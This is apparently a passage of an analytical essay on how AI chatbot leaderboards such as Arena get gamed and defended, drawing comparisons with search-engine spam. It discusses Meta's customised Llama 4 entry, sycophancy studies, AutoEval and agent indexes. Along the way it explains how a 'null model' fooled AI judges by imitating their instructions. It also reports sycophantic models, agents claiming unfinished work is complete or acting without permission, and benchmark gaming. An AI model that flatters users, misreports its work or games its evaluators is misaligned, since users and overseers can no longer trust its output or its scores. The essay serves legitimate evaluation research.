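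People also disagree about what good presentation is. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of 115 active Arena users and found an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. Much of this disagreement must be noise, because some of these users had voted in as few as 25 battles among 20 models. Still, a single coefficient for length averages the preferences of people who want a full explanation with those of people who want one line.

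The second of Huang, Wang and colleagues' arenas shows most clearly what this means for someone choosing a model. In ordinary scores, a version of Nemotron, an open model that the chip company NVIDIA had trained itself, led the model trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the AI agents, by 93 points. In adjusted scores it was 7 points behind, effectively a tie. The two models met directly 65 times in an extra round, and NVIDIA's won 39 to 18, with no winner in the other eight battles. Someone who trusted the adjusted scores would expect to like both equally, but these voters chose NVIDIA's answers about twice as often.

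An experiment could settle much of this by showing voters the same content with different formatting. LMSYS wrote in August 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them. In a related test, reported in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that an AI model had reworded. They tended to prefer the reworded versions, especially for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. But rewording can alter the content slightly, and clarity is a merit in a scientific text, so this test doesn't separate bias from quality either.

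### Features that nobody measures

Style control can adjust only for what it measures. Arena measures four features that are easy to count, but not tone, confidence, flattery or word choice. Liu and colleagues list confidence and agreement with the user among the things that reward models favour beyond correctness. Vocabulary variety had the largest positive coefficient in the French study, and a developer could probably increase a model's variety by training it to avoid repeating words. If all developers did this, vocabulary variety would become as poor a guide to quality as the author biographies that publishers added for Google.

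A developer could also benefit because the adjustment applies one average length effect to all prompts. Suppose voters want long answers to half of all prompts and do not care about length in the other half. A model that shortens its answers by one standard deviation only where voters do not care will win as often as before. But the adjustment compensates for shorter answers, so the model's score will rise. With Arena's 2024 coefficient, it would gain about 22 points, nearly as much as the 26 that separated first from tenth place in mid-November 2026. This would be fairly harmless, since users would get shorter answers they liked just as much, but the model would be no stronger than before.

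There is little direct evidence that developers have moved from measured features to unmeasured ones. The best hint is Arena's observation in April 2025 that newer models were more emotionally expressive. Style control had already been available for eight months, so developers could have been responding to it. But Arena did not make it the default until May 2025, and until then enthusiasm and heavy formatting both helped a model's headline rank. Developers may also have made their chatbots more cheerful because their own customers liked it, or as a side effect of training on people's ratings.

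At least one developer kept using the measured features. Mistral Large 2512 and Mistral Small 2603, whose names indicate releases in December 2025 and March 2026, were among the models that formatted their answers most heavily in the French study. Adjusting for formatting alone lowered Mistral Large from third place to 24th and Mistral Small from ninth to 33rd.

A better test would follow each developer's models over time. If style control caused a shift, length and formatting should have levelled off after May 2025 while tone, confidence or vocabulary kept changing, and the shift should be larger among developers who care most about Arena. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, but Compar:IA releases dated conversations that would allow at least part of it.

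## Have developers trained models to please voters?

Developers train almost every chatbot to please people to some extent. After a model has learned to predict text, they usually collect pairs of answers, record which answer people prefer, and train the model to write more like the preferred ones. A chatbot trained this way tends to do well on Arena even if nobody at the company has thought about the leaderboard, so the heavy formatting in Mistral's models could be an attempt to win votes or a by-product of this training.

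Deliberate tuning for an arena means choosing the training data, the instructions or the final version to appeal to its voters. Neither a high rank nor a gap between a model's rank and its usefulness elsewhere can show that a developer did this. According to The Decoder, the former OpenAI engineer Andrej Karpathy became "a bit suspicious" of Arena when a Gemini model ranked far above the rest but worked less well for him. Claude 3.5, one of the models he found most useful, ranked much lower. Ordinary preference training could produce the same mismatch, and Karpathy may want different things from a model than most voters do.

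If a company entered a version that its customers could not get, that would be much better evidence, because the main use of such a version is to score well. Training records showing that a company had trained on Arena votes or picked its final version by Arena score would also help, but outsiders rarely see them. Researchers could also test whether a model keeps its advantage with people other than Arena's voters. A model tuned to those voters should lose much of it, unlike one that people generally like.

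### Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest public case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model released in early April 2025. Meta's announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". This score put Meta in second place, but the model released for download was a different version.

Testers soon reported that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than elsewhere. Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that Maverick's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. In an 8 April statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clear that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a version customised for human preference. Arena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard,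 where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

The thirty-place gap makes the difference in quality look larger than it was, because scores were close together. The downloadable model was also better than its Arena rank suggests. It ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on an index of ability that combines many tests, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. Arena's style control did not reveal the problem, lowering the customised version only from second place to fifth. Length and formatting therefore probably explain only part of that version's lead over the downloadable one. Its tone, which style control did not measure, may explain some of the rest.

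A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the Arena entry was "a chat optimized version" that the company had experimented with, according to AiNews. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions. He said users saw uneven quality because some services had not yet set the model up properly. That may explain some complaints about the downloadable model, but it doesn't explain why Meta entered a different one in the Arena.

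Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter in an interview with the *Financial Times* in January 2026. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had improved its scores by using different models for different tests, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun did not run the team that built Llama 4, and his remarks were about benchmarks in general. They are also compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, since a team can use different models for different tests without training any of them on the questions.

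Meta had also privately tested 27 models on Arena in the weeks before the release. Together, these facts are strong evidence that Meta chose a version for Arena because voters liked it, but not that it trained that version on Arena's votes, which nobody outside the company has been able to establish.

### How close was this to cloaking?

Meta's entry resembles cloaking, the trick of showing a search engine one page and readers another. In both cases, the public gets something other than what was ranked.

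Unlike BMW's hidden pages, which were useless to readers, the customised Maverick was a working chatbot that many voters liked. Meta could have released it and had a fair claim to second place. Meta also disclosed part of what it had done by including the word "experimental" in both the announcement and the model's name on Arena. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions at the time, but that Meta had not mentioned that the result did not apply to the freely available model. A reader who saw the Arena score in an announcement about Llama 4 Maverick would probably have assumed it belonged to the released model.

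By adding the downloadable model, Arena made the same kind of comparison that search engines use to detect cloaking, but it had to wait for people to vote.

Arena now requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. A developer that wants a score published before a model's general release must also promise publicly to release the model within two weeks of the score and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

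The written confirmation applies only to these early releases. Arena requires other models to be publicly available already, which makes it harder to enter a secret substitute. However, the developer may choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), and the rules do not require it to match the one in the developer's own app. A company could therefore enter the model it sells but tell it to behave differently on Arena.

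### Training on Arena's data

A developer can also tune a model with Arena's own conversations. Arena allows this, and its rules provide for sharing conversation data from tests of unreleased models so that developers can improve them.

To estimate how much such data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, about 166,000 examples in all. The copies differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's usual mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

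The researchers then gave the models 500 difficult prompts from Arena-Hard, a fixed test that Arena's organisers had built from users' questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The models also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
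| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, or 112% of its starting value, the figure most reports quoted. By the rating formula, the model went from about 205 points behind Llama to level with it. Most of the gain came with the first 30% of Arena data. The model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, did not improve.

Arena objected that the result was not about its leaderboard, because Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed questions, an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation compares different models, so it doesn't guarantee that training that raises a model's Arena-Hard score would help it as much with real voters, particularly if the model learned habits that GPT-4o scores highly. The objection is a good reason not to expect a 205-point jump on Arena, but a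 weaker reason to doubt that the data helps at all.

Some of the benefit could come from knowing what people will ask. Of the December 2024 prompts in a set of nearly 200,000 that Cohere received through Arena, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Arena's users also have unusual interests. A released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

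MMLU is a poor test of whether this training improved the model overall, because a multiple-choice test can't measure how clearly a model explains things. In a fairer test, people who had never visited Arena would ask open-ended questions and choose between the three copies' answers. If they also preferred the copy trained on the most Arena data, the training would have taught it something that people in general want.

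### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In the same month as the Maverick affair, OpenAI showed that a company can go too far in pleasing users even without a leaderboard. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

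OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the combined effect of this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had thought the model felt "slightly off", but it did well in most of OpenAI's other tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts.

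Those trials resemble an arena in one respect, because OpenAI's measures include users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons. They show that approval from real users can mislead a developer even when the users are sincere and the developer wants to serve them. They are not evidence that OpenAI was trying to climb Arena's leaderboard.

### Flattery in 2026

Arena's voters mildly favor answers that agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, mostly researchers at Meta, used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user in 12,759 Arena battles. The preferred answer agreed more with the user in 28.4% of battles and less in 19.8%. When the two answers differed in how far they agreed, the one that agreed more won about 59% of the time.

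Agreement isn't a fault if the user is right, so the researchers also sorted the users' claims by whether they were valid. They compared Arena with HH-RLHF, a data set in which paid workers chose the more helpful answer, and Community Alignment, which collected the judgments of people in five countries. These are the gaps in percentage points:

| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
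|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The last row is the most worrying for Arena. When users made a moral claim that the grader considered wrong, voters favoured agreement more than when users stated valid facts. The figure is rough, since the researchers reported any category with more than 100 examples, and the agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways. Still, the contrast with Community Alignment suggests that whether human judges reward sycophancy depends on who votes and what they are asked to judge.

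However, most sycophancy may not come from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had mostly picked it up earlier, from ordinary text and from sample conversations they learned to imitate. These were small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Developers also often use older chatbots to write sample conversations, so some of the earlier sycophancy could come from models that people had already rewarded for it.

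Chatbots were still sycophantic in 2026, but they do not seem to have become more so. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. They also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and public policy. Their ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for whatever the user was leaning towards than against it. Participants found a more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable.

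A developer may also lose approval by making a model less flattering. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personalities and had about 400 people each use one version to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, the "objective" version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. But participants rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

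The two experiments suggest that developers have little to gain by making their chatbots more flattering, but could lose approval by making them less so. Neither experiment asked people to choose between two answers, as Arena does, so the incentive there could be somewhat different. Naveed and Fain created the personalities with system prompts alone, which Arena lets developers choose.

### Why tuning might never stop

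A developer that would rather not tune its model for a leaderboard may have to if its rivals do. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, analyses this as a game. Each developer has a model with a true ability θ and chooses how much effort e to put into tuning it for the test. The model's score, v(θ, e), rises with both, but each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its effort.

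Suppose developer A's model would score 80 without tuning and developer B's would score 79. First place is worth $10 million more than second, and a week of tuning costs $1 million and adds two points at first. If neither developer tunes, B can take the lead with one week of work. A then tunes to get ahead again, and the race continues until another round costs more than first place is worth. At that point B would do better to spend nothing. A can then stop too, which lets B take the lead cheaply again.

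A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Chen and colleagues prove that this game can have just one such outcome, in which no developer tunes at all and the models rank by true ability. It requires that, for every pair of neighbours on the leaderboard,

cost of overtaking the model above ≥ extra reward for its rank

If even one pair fails this condition, no stable outcome exists. Failure is more likely when scores are closer and rewards are larger, and Arena's top scores are very close.

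In their remedy, called tune-before-test, the organiser trains every model on the same data from the test's subject before scoring it, so that all of them have already made the easy gains. In the example, if another week of tuning would then add only 0.01 points, closing a one-point gap would take 100 weeks and cost $100 million, so B's developer would not bother.

Chen and colleagues estimated the effect using Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without preparation, one model could overtake another with 18 extra training steps. After the organiser had trained every model for 3,000 steps, overtaking would take at least 384,668 extra steps. The second figure is extrapolated from fitted curves and should not be taken literally, but the difference is enormous. Far less preparation might be enough in practice. For one pair of models,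 and assuming a reward worth 1,000 steps of effort, their formula gives about four steps of preparation.

The theory assumes that developers know each other's abilities and that scores have no noise. Neither is true on Arena. The tests also used correct answers instead of votes. To use the method, Arena would have to train every entry on the same set of past votes, so companies would have to let it modify their closed models. Voters would then be judging models that nobody could use. Meta's entry had the same problem, but here it would affect all developers equally.

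### Are these copied markers?

Author biographies on the web stopped being a useful guide to quality because search engines or their raters seemed to reward them and careless publishers could easily add them. The same two conditions apply to presentation on Arena. Voters reward length, formatting and agreement, and a developer can change all three with a system prompt or a short round of training, which is far less expensive than making a model more knowledgeable.

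The evidence that developers have copied these features on purpose is much weaker. Meta's customised model is a comparable case, but most other chatbots could have learned to write long, cheerful answers from ordinary preference training, so this style alone does not show that their developers were trying to win votes.

Also, no one has shown that presentation, like the biographies, has stopped indicating quality. Adjusting the French arena's ranking for formatting did not bring it closer to the results of ability tests. That comparison was too small to settle the question, but it gives no sign of such a change.

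Arena reasonably argues that developers should try to please its users. In the reply quoted by The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. Unlike a fake biography, clear headings are useful to readers, and a model that has learned to use them does so for everyone who asks it a question. A model can also help people while pleasing them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used the ordinary chatbot, which was sycophantic, did somewhat better on tasks with correct answers than people who had no chatbot.

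This argument works best for qualities voters can judge for themselves. People know whether they find a table easy to read or a joke annoying, and a developer that gives them what they like is improving its product. They are less able to judge whether a confident answer is correct or whether a chatbot should have challenged them, so they may take confidence or agreement as a sign of good advice. A developer that trains for those signs without improving the advice is doing what the careless publishers did, even if it only wants to make users happy.

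## Which defences carried over from search, and which did not?

A defence has carried over from search if a leaderboard uses it and there is evidence that it works there. Many defences meet only one of these conditions. Arena filters out suspicious votes, for example, but has not published how many false votes the filter catches. You-Rank-We-Rank, the scoring method that removes most of the advantage of clones, did well in simulations, but Arena has not adopted it.

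### Secrecy

Google keeps its ranking formula secret because spammers who knew which signals it rewards would manufacture those signals. Arena publishes its formula in Arena-Rank, a free software package that Arena describes as the code behind all its leaderboards. Anyone can run it on a set of released votes and get scores with margins of error.

Arena has become less open with the votes themselves. In an earlier version of its rules, it promised to publish every vote behind the leaderboard from July 2025, but in the April 2026 version it mentions only "a fraction of the data". Arena still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with what it releases. With a fraction of the votes, an outsider can check how the formula works but cannot reproduce the current ranking or see which votes Arena left out.

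Arena also keeps its vote filters secret. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, but it did not disclose the threshold it used or how many votes it removed.

Keeping a filter secret matters more than keeping the formula secret. An attacker can learn from the Bradley-Terry formula only that a model should win more battles, especially against strong opponents. But an attacker who knew that a filter suspended anyone who gave the same response 100 times in a row would change the response after 99.

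Publishing the votes helps attackers somewhat, as Min and colleagues found, but it also helps outsiders find problems. Without individual votes, Huang, Shen and colleagues could not have shown how few votes decided first place. Delaying publication by a few months would preserve most of the votes' value to auditors while giving attackers older data.

Google had to defend its secrecy in court. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and the US government asked him to make the company share data with rivals. Google objected that some of this data would also help spammers. In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors a list of the pages in its index, each page's spam score, and some of its records of searches and clicks, but not its formulas.

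Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the sharing. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, told the court that fighting spam depends on obscurity and that leaked spam scores would help spammers avoid detection. This is a strong argument for keeping the scores secret, because a spammer could compare pages that passed with pages that failed and work out the difference without seeing any formula. A list of the votes Arena had discarded would be just as useful to someone casting false votes.

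Leaks have revealed parts of search engines' formulas. In January 2023, source code from Yandex, the largest Russian search engine, exposed 1,922 ranking factors. In May 2024, internal documents from Google described about 14,000 features its systems could record, but not how much each one counted towards rankings. Search marketers studied both leaks closely. Neither caused an obvious collapse in the quality of results, although outsiders could easily have missed a small decline.

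### Sanctions

Google's staff can demote or remove a site by hand, which Google calls a manual action. The owner receives a message describing the violation and can file a reconsideration request after fixing it. Around 2014, Cutts said Google took roughly 400,000 manual actions a month and received 20,000 reconsideration requests, or one for every twenty actions. Most of the sites whose owners didn't file a request probably belonged to spammers who had expected to lose them and had moved on to new domains.

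A penalty matters more to a company that cannot change its name. In January 2012 Google demoted the download page of its own browser, Chrome, for at least 60 days after a marketing campaign produced a paid link that broke Google's rules. But J.C. Penney's repeated violations suggest that even a large company may risk a penalty if earlier ones were mild or it thinks nobody will check again.

Penalties should work well on major AI developers, because they cannot discard their names either. But Arena has hardly used them. When Arena removes a model for breaking its rules, the removal lasts only until Arena can evaluate the model again. The rules set no minimum suspension and do not restrict the developer's future tests.

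Between August 2025 and October 2026, Arena's changelog described no removal as a punishment. In June 2026, for instance, Arena removed a preview of Qwen3.7 Plus from one leaderboard on the same day it added the finished model.

Arena was also lenient after the Llama 4 affair. In the statement reproduced by Willison, it said that Meta's "interpretation of our policy" had not matched what it expected, and promised to update the rules. It announced no penalty, and Meta's Muse Spark models joined its leaderboards in 2026. The bad publicity probably hurt Meta much more than Arena's response did.

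Removing a model until the next test takes away only what the developer gained, just as a search engine does when it ignores a bought link. This deters little unless the developer fears for its reputation. A six-month ban on private testing would deter developers more, without depriving users of a released model. But Arena sells evaluations to the developers it would have to punish.

### Trusted judges

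TrustRank kept spam out of the top of a ranking by spreading trust from 178 hand-checked sites. Leaderboard operators could do something similar by counting only the votes of people they have checked.

Arena's Expert leaderboard, introduced in November 2025, filters prompts rather than voters. It uses only the 5.5% of prompts that are most specific and show the deepest reasoning, while an older category of hard prompts includes about a third. People who can write a specialist question may well be better at judging the answers, but an attacker can ask a chatbot to write one.

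The Expert leaderboard also uses only 5.5% of the votes. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so its margins are about 4.3 times as wide. A margin of ±5 points becomes ±21. Arena reports that expert prompts separate models more sharply, which makes up for some of the lost precision.

Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, does check its voters. The votes on SEAL Showdown come from its own network of contributors in more than 100 countries. Contributors can use leading chatbots for free and choose whether to vote on the answers. Scale knows their age, education, profession and language, so it can publish separate rankings for different groups. Faking a contributor account is harder than voting as an anonymous visitor, but Scale does not seem to have tested how many fake accounts get through. Readers also have to trust Scale, which sold a 49% stake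 in June 2025 to Meta, a company that develops its own models.

Prolific, a British company that recruits people for research, tried to make the voters on its HUMAINE leaderboard representative of the population. It recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain to talk to 28 models and compare them on five qualities. Prolific then weighted the results to match census data. These fixed weights also limit how much one group can change the ranking by voting more often.

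Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best by this measure. Participants' preferences differed most by age, and some models' ranks changed substantially between age groups. A leaderboard with mostly young voters may therefore be a poor guide for older people. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. Checking who the voters are does not help them judge qualities that a short conversation rarely reveals.

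Prolific gave up breadth for this control. Its panel covered 28 models and two mostly English-speaking countries, whereas Arena ranks around 300 models and takes prompts from anywhere. Evaluating each new model with a panel also costs money.

The best evidence for using experts is still the experiment by Wu and Aji, in which experts marked down long answers with serious mistakes and crowd workers did not. It shows that experts can judge better, but not that a panel would resist a determined attacker.

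### A model that votes

Google combines many signals, so a spammer who fakes links may still score poorly on text or clicks. In 2026 Arena also added several scores that do not depend directly on people choosing between two anonymous answers. One of them, introduced in July, adjusts the ranking for factual accuracy.

Later that month Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a score within hours instead of days. Arena first trains a reward model on millions of past votes. It then takes real prompts that other models have already answered and has the new model answer them too. If the reward model gives answers A and B the numbers r_A and r_B, it casts a fractional vote:

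P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If model A scores 2.0 and model B scores 1.5, A gets 0.62 of a vote and B gets 0.38. Arena combines these votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates the scores as usual. It labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the live one. In head-to-head comparisons, AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the true gap was over 10 points, and every time when it was over 15. This is good evidence that it can sort strong models from weak ones, but the gaps between leading models are often smaller than 10 points.

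An attacker cannot open a fake account and vote in AutoEval, although fake votes could still enter the data used to train it. The larger risk is a bias in the reward model, because it affects every vote, whereas different people's odd preferences partly cancel out. If a habit in a model's answers adds 0.1 to the reward for each one, the model gains about 17 points (0.1 × 174), however many prompts Arena uses.

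Arena has shown that a developer can learn a lot from its votes. In October 2026 Arena described training image models on 5 million votes, along with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. This took the open model FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. Real users vote there, so the model must have learned something they liked. A developer with a good copy of AutoEval's reward model could use it in the same way, but might also learn to exploit its quirks.

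AutoEval could also make private testing more effective. Arena suggests using it to shortlist promising models from a large pool before a full evaluation. AutoEval can rank a model in under an hour, so a developer would no longer have to wait for thousands of people to vote on each version. The best-scoring version will have done well partly because it happens to suit the reward model, so human votes are still needed to correct that version's score.

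### Empty answers and biased judges

Researchers had exposed the weaknesses of AI judges well before AutoEval. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard-Auto, the automatic test that Singh and colleagues later used, and described it in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. An AI judge does all the voting, which costs about $20 per model. The test's ranking correlates highly with Arena's, but a stricter comparison of 20 leading models gave a Kendall's tau of 0.80, meaning the two rankings put roughly one pair of models in ten in a different order.

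In October 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues entered a "null model", a program that gave the same useless answer to every question, in two automatic tests. The answer imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge compared a fake pair of answers instead of the responses to the real question. The null model scored 83 out of 100 on Arena-Hard-Auto. On AlpacaEval 2.0 its length-adjusted win rate was 86.5%, higher than the best genuine entries. A person would have rejected its answer immediately. The researchers did not need to see the test questions to write the answer. Neither rewording the judge's instructions nor filtering out improbable text reliably stopped the attack.

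The problem also occurred outside public tests. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that AI models used to check answers during training often accepted a lone colon, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. They largely fixed this by training a checker on thousands of openings that contained no solution and were marked as wrong. That April, Arena-Hard's organisers released a second version with new questions and newer judges. These fixes resemble Google's early click filters, which engineers often wrote after an attack succeeded.

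AutoEval's reward model produces a number instead of following written instructions, so the null model's trick might not work on it. But Arena's published tests used ordinary answers, so they provide little evidence of how the reward model would handle deliberately deceptive ones.

An AI judge can also be biased when nobody is attacking it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) showed that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own text. The better a model became at this through training, the more it favoured its own answers. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. If a leaderboard uses only one judge, the developer of that judge has an advantage without doing anything dishonest.

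### Scores from agents at work

In June 2026 Arena began ranking AI agents by their results on users' real tasks. Its software assigns models to sessions at random and compares the results. If 62% of one model's tasks succeed and the average for all models is 55%, the model's effect is +7 percentage points.

Arena explains that the first version averaged five signals. Two recorded whether users marked a task as successful and whether they praised the agent more than they complained. The others measured whether the agent corrected mistakes when told to, how quickly it recovered from command-line errors, and whether it tried to use tools that did not exist.

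Two of these signals rewarded the wrong behaviour. The corrections signal counted only what happened after a user pointed out a mistake. An agent that made 20 mistakes and fixed 18 would score 90%, while an agent that made two and fixed one would score 50%. The command-line signal ignored sessions with no errors, so an agent got no credit for flawless work. In the autumn Arena changed both signals to reward agents for avoiding mistakes. There is no sign that developers exploited the old versions, but an agent trained to make small errors and quickly fix them could have scored well.

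Arena introduced the Agent Arena Index, based on more than 10.9 million sessions, on 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of the company's changelog. Arena also dropped the signal that tracked calls to nonexistent tools because leading models now rarely make them.

How Arena combines its signals can change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first for completed tasks, 8 points ahead of Fable. Fable was seventh on the text leaderboard that week. Two of the index's four signals still come from users approving or praising the work, so flattery or false approval could raise both.

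A separate Alignment Index, launched on 8 October, counts failures in which an agent acts without permission, presents unfinished work as complete, or attributes a choice to a user who never made it. The first version covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions, and relied on users to object when an agent failed.

On 17 November Arena switched to AI judges from several laboratories. The judges read each sampled session in full, including the output of the agent's tools, and a session counts as a failure only if most of them agree that it failed. According to Releasebot, measured failure rates generally rose but rankings stayed broadly the same.

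If three judges each miss 10% of failures and their mistakes are independent, the majority will miss 2.8%. If one judge never reports failures by its own laboratory's model, the other two must both detect each one, and the majority will miss 19% of that model's failures. A majority vote doesn't help with a type of failure that all the judges miss. Arena's announcement did not give the number of judges or rule out judges rating models from their own laboratories.

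Arena also published some of the principles the judges follow. For example, if a user asks for slides that include everything in their notes, an agent that hands over slides covering seven of the eight points has made a false claim of completion. Training the agent to admit the omission improves it, while training it to use more bold text may not. But an agent could avoid unauthorised actions by asking permission for everything. Users would probably rate such an agent poorly on the Agent Arena Index, so the two indexes are more useful together.

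On 3 December Arena released a safety leaderboard that has the same problem in a simpler form. According to *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, Arena gave 735 dangerous requests to 15 open-weight models. Each model received every request five times in an isolated environment, and other AI models judged what it did. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

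In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken some action, which a judge reading only the final message would have missed. False votes cannot affect this ranking, but a model that did nothing would comply with 0% of the requests and come first. The score therefore means little without a measure of how useful each model is.

### The verdicts

Two simpler defences pass both parts of the test. Comparing the ranked version with the public one exposed cloaking in search and Meta's customised Maverick on the leaderboard. Correcting for position bias works for both clicks and votes, because the organiser can estimate the bias from its own records and remove it.

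| Defence | Record in search | Use on leaderboards | Evidence on leaderboards | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret formula | Hinders spammers and auditors | Arena publishes its formula | Little sign that this has helped attackers | No |
| Secret filters | Google guards its spam signals | Arena hides its vote filters | None published | Unproven |
| Sanctions | Hurt established firms more than spammers | Removal until the next test | No sign of deterrence | No |
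| Trusted judges | TrustRank removed spam from the top | Scale and Prolific check voters | Experts notice more errors; attacks untested | Partly |
| Mixed signals | Central to Google's ranking | AutoEval and the agent indexes | AutoEval matches votes except in close contests; attacks untested | Partly |
| Comparing versions | Exposed cloaking | Arena tests the public model | Exposed Meta's customised Maverick | Yes |
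| Correcting for position | Google adjusted a click signal | Arena adjusts for left-hand bias | Arena measured the bias and fitted a correction | Yes |
| Devaluing | Removed much of the reason to attack rivals with links | Arena ignores suspect votes | Effect on real attacks unknown | Unproven |
| Logins and rate limits | Weak against botnets | Arena limits daily votes | A program still submitted 100 votes | Unproven |
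| Anomaly tests | Caught crude click fraud | Arena removes unusual voters | Simulations only; careful attackers escaped | Unproven |
| Clone-resistant scoring | New formulas did not stop link farms | Absent from Arena's rules | Simulations only | No |
| Adjusting for presentation | Limits on repeated words reduced stuffing | Style control is Arena's default | Large changes in rank, but no closer match with ability tests | Partly |

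## Where does the comparison between search and leaderboards fail?

Only two of the twelve defences have clearly carried over, partly because a leaderboard differs from a search engine in who competes, what the organiser controls, how people discover mistakes and who pays. Some of these differences make a leaderboard easier to defend, and others make it harder.

### Dozens of developers instead of millions of sites

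Google ranks pages from millions of sites, and a spammer who loses one site can register another domain for a few dollars. Arena ranks models from a few dozen developers with reputations to protect. Gaming the leaderboard should therefore be easier to deter than search spam, although Arena has hardly used penalties.

Model developers also watch each other closely. Cohere's questions about its own model led to the audit of private testing, whereas a small dress shop outranked by J.C. Penney had little chance of discovering the store's paid links.

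Having few competitors also has disadvantages. Google could train its spam detectors on huge numbers of examples, but there is only one well-documented case of a customised model on Arena, and a detector cannot learn much from one case. Arena also needs each competitor more than Google needs any one website. If a search engine drops one of the thousands of sites that sell dresses, few people will notice. Without Google's models, Arena's text leaderboard for 16 to 22 November 2026 would have lost its top three entries.

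None of this helps against false votes, because voters can be as anonymous as web spammers. About half of Arena's users had logged in by late 2025, according to the notes to *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, Latent Space's interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos.

### Arena chooses the pairs

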